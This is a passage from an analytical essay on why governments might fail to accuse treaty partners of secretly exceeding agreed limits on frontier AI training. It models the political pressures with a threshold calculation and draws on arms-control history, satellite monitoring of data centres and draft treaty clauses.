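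Beijing gave Washington little credit for reportedly holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek. Experts quoted in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the delay, if true, was "a positive signal". The foreign ministry's spokesman only told Washington to stop politicising trade.

The Pentagon, by contrast, expanded its list of companies that it links to the Chinese military that same June, within weeks of Trump's visit to Beijing. Analysts saw this as a test of the stability that the leaders had just agreed on, according to Shi (2026), in *How will the Pentagon’s expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi’s US visit?* China retaliated on 22 June by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including a shipbuilding-services arm of the defence company L3Harris and two rare-earth producers,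 as Xinhua announced in *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The listing and the retaliation did not prevent Trump's next summit with Xi, who came to Washington in September.

Trump found another way to protect the relationship. *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* (Seth, 2026) reports that, in an interview during his May visit, he dismissed concerns about Chinese state espionage as routine and something both countries do. A leader could say the same of undeclared training runs. If everyone does it, she doesn't have to announce a betrayal or admit she misjudged anything. Under a treaty, though, she would also be hinting that her own country cheats.

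### Leaders who inherit a deal they dislike

A leader who campaigned against the agreement can use an accusation to claim that he was right, so his S is negative. At an S of −10, the baseline threshold falls from 0.58 to 0.38, and he would accuse the partner on the second analyst's estimate of 44 per cent. Reagan was close to this position. He had called SALT II, which he inherited from Jimmy Carter, fatally flawed. He kept to its limits for several years, but he accused Moscow of breaking them and abandoned his commitment to them in May 1986.

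In his first term, Trump inherited the INF Treaty with Russia and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. His administration declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in December 2018. The evidence was strong, and NATO's members agreed that Russia had violated the treaty. Trump also accused Iran of violating the spirit of the nuclear deal, and he left it in May 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. A leader who wants to leave a deal may expose a real violation sooner, but may also exaggerate weak evidence.

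Other governments therefore have to consider who is making the accusation. Suppose they begin with a 25 per cent suspicion that the partner has cheated. They think a sceptical leader would accuse a guilty partner 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 40 per cent of the time, so the sceptic's accusation raises their estimate from 25 per cent to only 43 per cent. They think the leader who signed the deal would accuse a guilty partner only 40 per cent of the time and an innocent one 2 per cent of the time, so the signer's accusation raises it from 25 per cent to 87 per cent. The signer's silence should reassure them little, because it lowers the estimate only to 17 per cent, while the sceptic's silence would lower it to 5 per cent.

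A partner that intends to cheat has reason to do so while the leader who signed the deal is still in power. Even if it expects a hostile successor to investigate, it can finish many ten-week training runs before the next election. If the United States cheated, it could expect Beijing's reluctance to acknowledge the violation to last longer, because Xi has no fixed term. With no opposition party to embarrass him for signing the deal, Xi would have less reason to hide a violation, but he would also face no party that could force him to admit what he knew.

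## How the five pressures add up, and what pushes governments to speak

A leader who has staked her name on a deal will usually have other reasons not to accuse a partner of breaking it. The partner may also supply her country's factories, blame a private company for the training run, and have neighbours who would start training their own models if they learned of the violation. The threshold calculation can show roughly how these pressures combine, but its numbers are invented, so the result is theoretical. The other evidence comes from unsigned draft treaties, a game-theoretic model, published estimates of China's computing power, and two American accusations that went badly.

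### The pressures one at a time, then together

In the baseline case, a government should accuse its partner once it is 58 per cent sure of the violation. The table shows the threshold when each pressure acts alone and when only the other four act.

| Pressure | What changes | Threshold with only this pressure | Threshold with only the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous evidence | X falls from 20 to 10, because silence is easier to excuse | 0.64 | 1.92 |
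| Private firms | r falls from 0.4 to 0.3, because the state can hide behind a company | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| Commercial ties | K rises from 10 to 20 | 0.77 | 1.90 |
| Fear of a race | L rises from 30 to 50 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| Leader's stake | K rises by 8 | 0.73 | 2.00 |

The ministers in the hypothetical case, with their 70 per cent estimate, would still speak if ambiguity were the only pressure on them, but any one of the other four pressures would be enough to keep them silent.

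When all five pressures apply, r is 0.3, X is 10, K is 28 and L is 50. F + K is 48, and D is 30 + 5 + 20 − 35 = 20, so the threshold is 48/20 = 2.4. Because this is above 1, the government stays silent even if it is certain of the violation.

Adding the five pressures' separate increases to the baseline would give a threshold of only about 1.35. The true figure is higher because their effects multiply. Trade and the leader's stake raise the numerator from 30 to 48, while the other three pressures cut the denominator from 52 to 20. This makes it hard to get governments to speak. Removing any two pressures still leaves the threshold above 1, and even the most helpful pair to remove, private firms and fear of a race, lowers it only to 1.02. Ministers with a 70 per cent estimate would speak only if every pressure except ambiguity were removed.

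The sizes of the five changes are guesses, and some of the changes may overlap. For example, a cancelled summit could count as both lost trade and damage to the leader. But if every change were half as large, the threshold would still be 1.07.

### Would leaders who fear AI speak anyway?

The calculation so far keeps B, the value of reversing the violation, at 100. With all five pressures in force, D equals 0.3B − 10. The threshold falls to 0.8 when D is 60, so B must rise to about 233. For the ministers to speak at 70 per cent, B would have to reach about 262.

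The main objection to the forecast that governments will stay silent is that B would be at least that large. On this view, governments will limit frontier AI only if it frightens them, and frightened leaders won't overlook a violation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods, makes this argument for its draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

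In a companion post about secret projects, MIRI predicts that leaders who share its fears will be "aggressive about enforcement". MIRI expects them to spend billions on better verification if the first attempt falls short, and to threaten to destroy AI infrastructure that its owner refuses to open. The post compares this with how American life changed to fight the Second World War. The prediction depends on leaders sharing those fears, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist today.

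One reply is that each country would still gain by cheating. A government that secretly goes a little beyond the limit keeps the whole advantage but bears only part of the added danger. If both governments became more afraid, they would agree on a lower limit, and each would then be tempted to exceed it. The counterargument is that states sometimes keep promises even when breaking them would benefit them.

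A model from RAND helps to separate what is right in each view. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose a cautious or an accelerated path to AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. Let g be the advantage of arriving first instead of second, and x the chance that a cautious country still arrives first when its rival accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. Each country accelerates whatever the other does if:

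(0.5 − x)g > c

Suppose g is 100 and x is 0.2, so that accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 30. Both countries race if c is 20, but if c is 50, each does better by staying cautious as long as the other does too. Enough shared fear can therefore make an agreement stable, as MIRI hopes.

But if one country believes that the other is already accelerating, its best choice is to accelerate too. The shared danger is the same either way, and joining the race raises its chance of arriving first from 0.2 to 0.5. An accusation would give other governments this belief about the accused country. The model may exaggerate the effect because it treats two accelerating countries as no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation.

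Fear of AI can therefore raise L, the loss from a wider race, as well as B. At r = 0.3, raising B from 100 to 233 adds 40 to D, but raising L from 50 to 107 subtracts 40. Fear makes an accusation more attractive only if L rises by less than about 43 per cent of the rise in B. This is the weakest point in MIRI's argument, since people who think superintelligence would be fatal have the most to lose from a race that ends in it.

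Governments may also need to fear AI more to keep a treaty than to sign it. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a commenter imagined that both governments had an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence undetected. They would need to be much more convinced of the danger to refuse to use it than they had been when they made the deal. That fear could fade after a few quiet years, particularly if the treaty was preventing the accidents that might revive it.

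A chapter on AI in *Arms Control, Allied Assurance, and Russia's War in Ukraine* (Dodge, Payne and Hochberg, 2026) rejects such treaties altogether. It puts the chance that one would really limit frontier work in autocracies at "essentially zero". It argues that American firms would obey because their courts enforce treaties, while China would take the benefits and use its national power to block enforcement. It cites the Versailles Treaty as a precedent. The other parties knew that Germany was violating that treaty but lacked the will to impose consequences that would have stopped the violations.

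The Versailles example shows that governments can know about a violation and tolerate it. The "essentially zero" claim is less convincing because it comes with no calculation and, according to the chapter, the AI model Claude largely drafted the passage. China closed factories that were making banned CFC-11, so Beijing does sometimes enforce a treaty when it has little to gain from the violation. A violation involving a frontier AI model would be a much harder test. Dodge and colleagues also assume that the violator will be an autocracy, so they leave out a secret American project that Beijing decides to overlook.

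### Who would want the violation exposed

Rivalry pushes governments to speak. A country that expects little from its partner has less trade and goodwill to lose, so K is low. The country also gains more from stopping the run, because the new model might be used against it. But rivalry also makes other governments suspect its motives.

A hostile legislature can make silence harder. In 2015 the US Congress passed a law requiring the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with its nuclear deal. A president who knew of a violation could no longer stay silent without signing a false statement. Donald Trump certified twice in 2017 and then refused, on the formal ground that the deal did not justify the sanctions relief Iran was getting. A duty to certify can expose a violation, but it also gives a leader who dislikes the deal regular chances to undermine it.

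In the calculation, legislators raise both the probability that a government's silence is exposed (e) and the harm to the government if it is (X). With all five pressures in force, eX would have to rise from 5 to 45 to bring the threshold down to 0.8. If the probability of exposure were 90 per cent, X would have to be 50 units, five times the assumed figure. Questions in parliament would probably not do that much harm, but the prospect of losing an election might.

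Companies could press for an accusation too. A developer that has given up large training runs would lose customers to a foreign firm that hasn't. The developer might notice that the foreign firm's new model is better than the firm's declared compute should allow, though a clever algorithm could also explain that. American steelmakers in a similar position can file an antidumping petition, and the Commerce Department must normally decide within 20 days whether to investigate. A treaty could require governments to answer AI developers as quickly. But developers might prefer permission to resume their own large training runs over an accusation, and chipmakers that sell to the suspect would lobby against accusing it.

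### What outsiders can see

Researchers outside government can already find large AI data centres and publish what they see. On 6 November 2026 the research group Epoch AI updated its estimate for a Huawei site at Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia. According to *Huawei Horinger*, the site's chips can do the work of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a common measure, and draw 170 megawatts. The estimate combines satellite images with a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on chip supply. In *Satellite Explorer*, Epoch AI judged that one building was operating in August, partly because coloured smears in a satellite image showed that some of its cooling fans were turning.

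If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the invented case, such a site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. The turning fans don't show whether it is doing so. A satellite image shows only the capacity to break a rule, whereas the scientists who traced CFC-11 to eastern China measured the forbidden gas itself.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested the method on a site in the United Arab Emirates and on xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Company announcements did not always match the images. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a newspaper could afford them. But they can't show the chips, and the method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may sit in ordinary buildings. The study isn't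 fully independent support for Epoch AI, because its author had worked on Epoch's database.

Outsiders may sometimes know as much as officials. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its own estimate of China's compute and expresses only a hope that the US government secretly has a credible one.

Suppose that outsiders publish a report of an undeclared run while all five pressures are in force. Silence is now 90 per cent likely to embarrass the government, and L falls from 50 to 10 because other countries have already heard the news. The threshold then drops from 2.4 to 0.92. If the partner also retaliates less against a government that merely confirms a published report, K might fall from 28 to 20, and the threshold to 0.77. But L stays high if other governments wait for official confirmation before they believe the report, as Washington expected them to do over Israel's bomb.

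### Accusing on weak evidence

The pressures that push governments to speak can also lead them to make false accusations. In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of poison warfare in Southeast Asia. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which a laboratory had found fungal toxins. Haig's announcement began the "Yellow Rain" charge against the Soviet Union and its allies. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain later tested many more samples and failed to find the toxins. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were largely pollen and concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and a few specialists still defend parts of it.

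In February 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to question. UN inspectors were back in Iraq and wanted months more to work. The United States invaded in March. A presidential commission later concluded that American intelligence had been wrong in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

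Iraq is a warning especially about the shared-fear argument. If B is 233 and the other terms are at baseline, the threshold falls to 0.28. A frightened government would then accuse a partner even if it was two and a half times as likely to be innocent as guilty. The leaders MIRI imagines would also expect a suspect to prove that it had no dangerous project. Washington made a similar demand of Iraq, which could not prove that it had no hidden weapons. An innocent government could open one data centre to inspectors but would struggle to show that it had no others.

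A false accusation that leads to an air strike does far more than 20 units of harm. Raising F to 200 brings the threshold back up to 0.74, but only if the leader gives weight to harm suffered by the accused country. Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating but each can settle for a rabbit alone. They warn that overestimating the other side's threat could start a spiral of escalation. An accusation based on a misread power meter could start one as easily as a real violation.

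### Treaty clauses and what they would leave unsolved

**Defining breaches in advance** would reduce ambiguity, especially if the treaty banned something easier to see than a training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The hypothetical data centre's 50,000 chips would then be a violation whatever they were computing, and the ministers would have to prove only that the site was unmonitored. The agreement Daley sketches would also set the consequences of a breach in advance, so ministers could not delay by debating the penalty.

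The clause would not help if the owner of a monitored site misused the site. At a limit of 10²⁴ operations, 50,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in about 14 hours. The low chip limit could also get governments into the habit of overlooking breaches. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so universities and small companies would often break the rule by accident.

**Making states answer for firms** would remove the excuse that a company acted alone. The MIRI draft requires each state to prevent prohibited research by anyone in its jurisdiction. It also covers a company in one country that hires a worker in a second to operate chips in a third, and holds each of the three states responsible for its part. This solves the legal problem of attribution, but a state that is liable for a run may still refuse to stop it. Liability could even make it harder for another government to speak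 up, because that government could no longer blame only the company.

**Keeping penalties separate from trade** would protect exporters from their own government's sanctions. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the AI Futures Project's plan, under which computing capacity built since the deal was signed would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the centres could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Other proposals do use trade. Daley suggests suspending market access as one of several graduated penalties, and the MIRI draft lists trade restrictions among the steps to try before force.

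No clause of this kind can stop the accused partner from retaliating through trade. China could still withhold gallium, whatever penalties the treaty set. A kill switch would also make a mistaken accusation much more damaging, so a government might hesitate longer before using it.

**Confidential first steps** would ease fear of a race and spare the leader a public admission. In the MIRI draft, a government notifies the suspect and the treaty's Executive Council. The suspect must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council can then hold closed technical sessions. These deadlines are short enough for a ten-week run but too long for a 14-hour one. Secrecy also lets both governments bury the complaint, and Carnegie and Carson's model suggests that if other countries learn that this happens, silence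 will no longer reassure them.

**Monitors with less discretion** could reduce the influence of anxious leaders and trade ministries. An agreement could require inspectors to visit a site whenever its power use didn't match its declarations, then report the result to every party. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification systems of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, partly on whether inspections were automatic. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at about 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. The scores came from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose, so small differences mean little. A more useful finding is that the politics of the negotiations explained exceptions like the weak Biological Weapons Convention better than the danger of the weapons did. Wan and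 colleagues expect oversight of frontier AI to remain selective.

The MIRI draft shows how hard it is for governments to give up discretion. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centre. The accuser could still impose sanctions, sabotage the site or bomb it. An accuser that used force would have to publish its reasons as soon as security allowed, so it could not keep the accusation secret indefinitely. Short of these measures, the accuser could ask questions, but the suspect could block any inspection.

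The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, so the suspected country can't block it alone. But a government still has to request the inspection.
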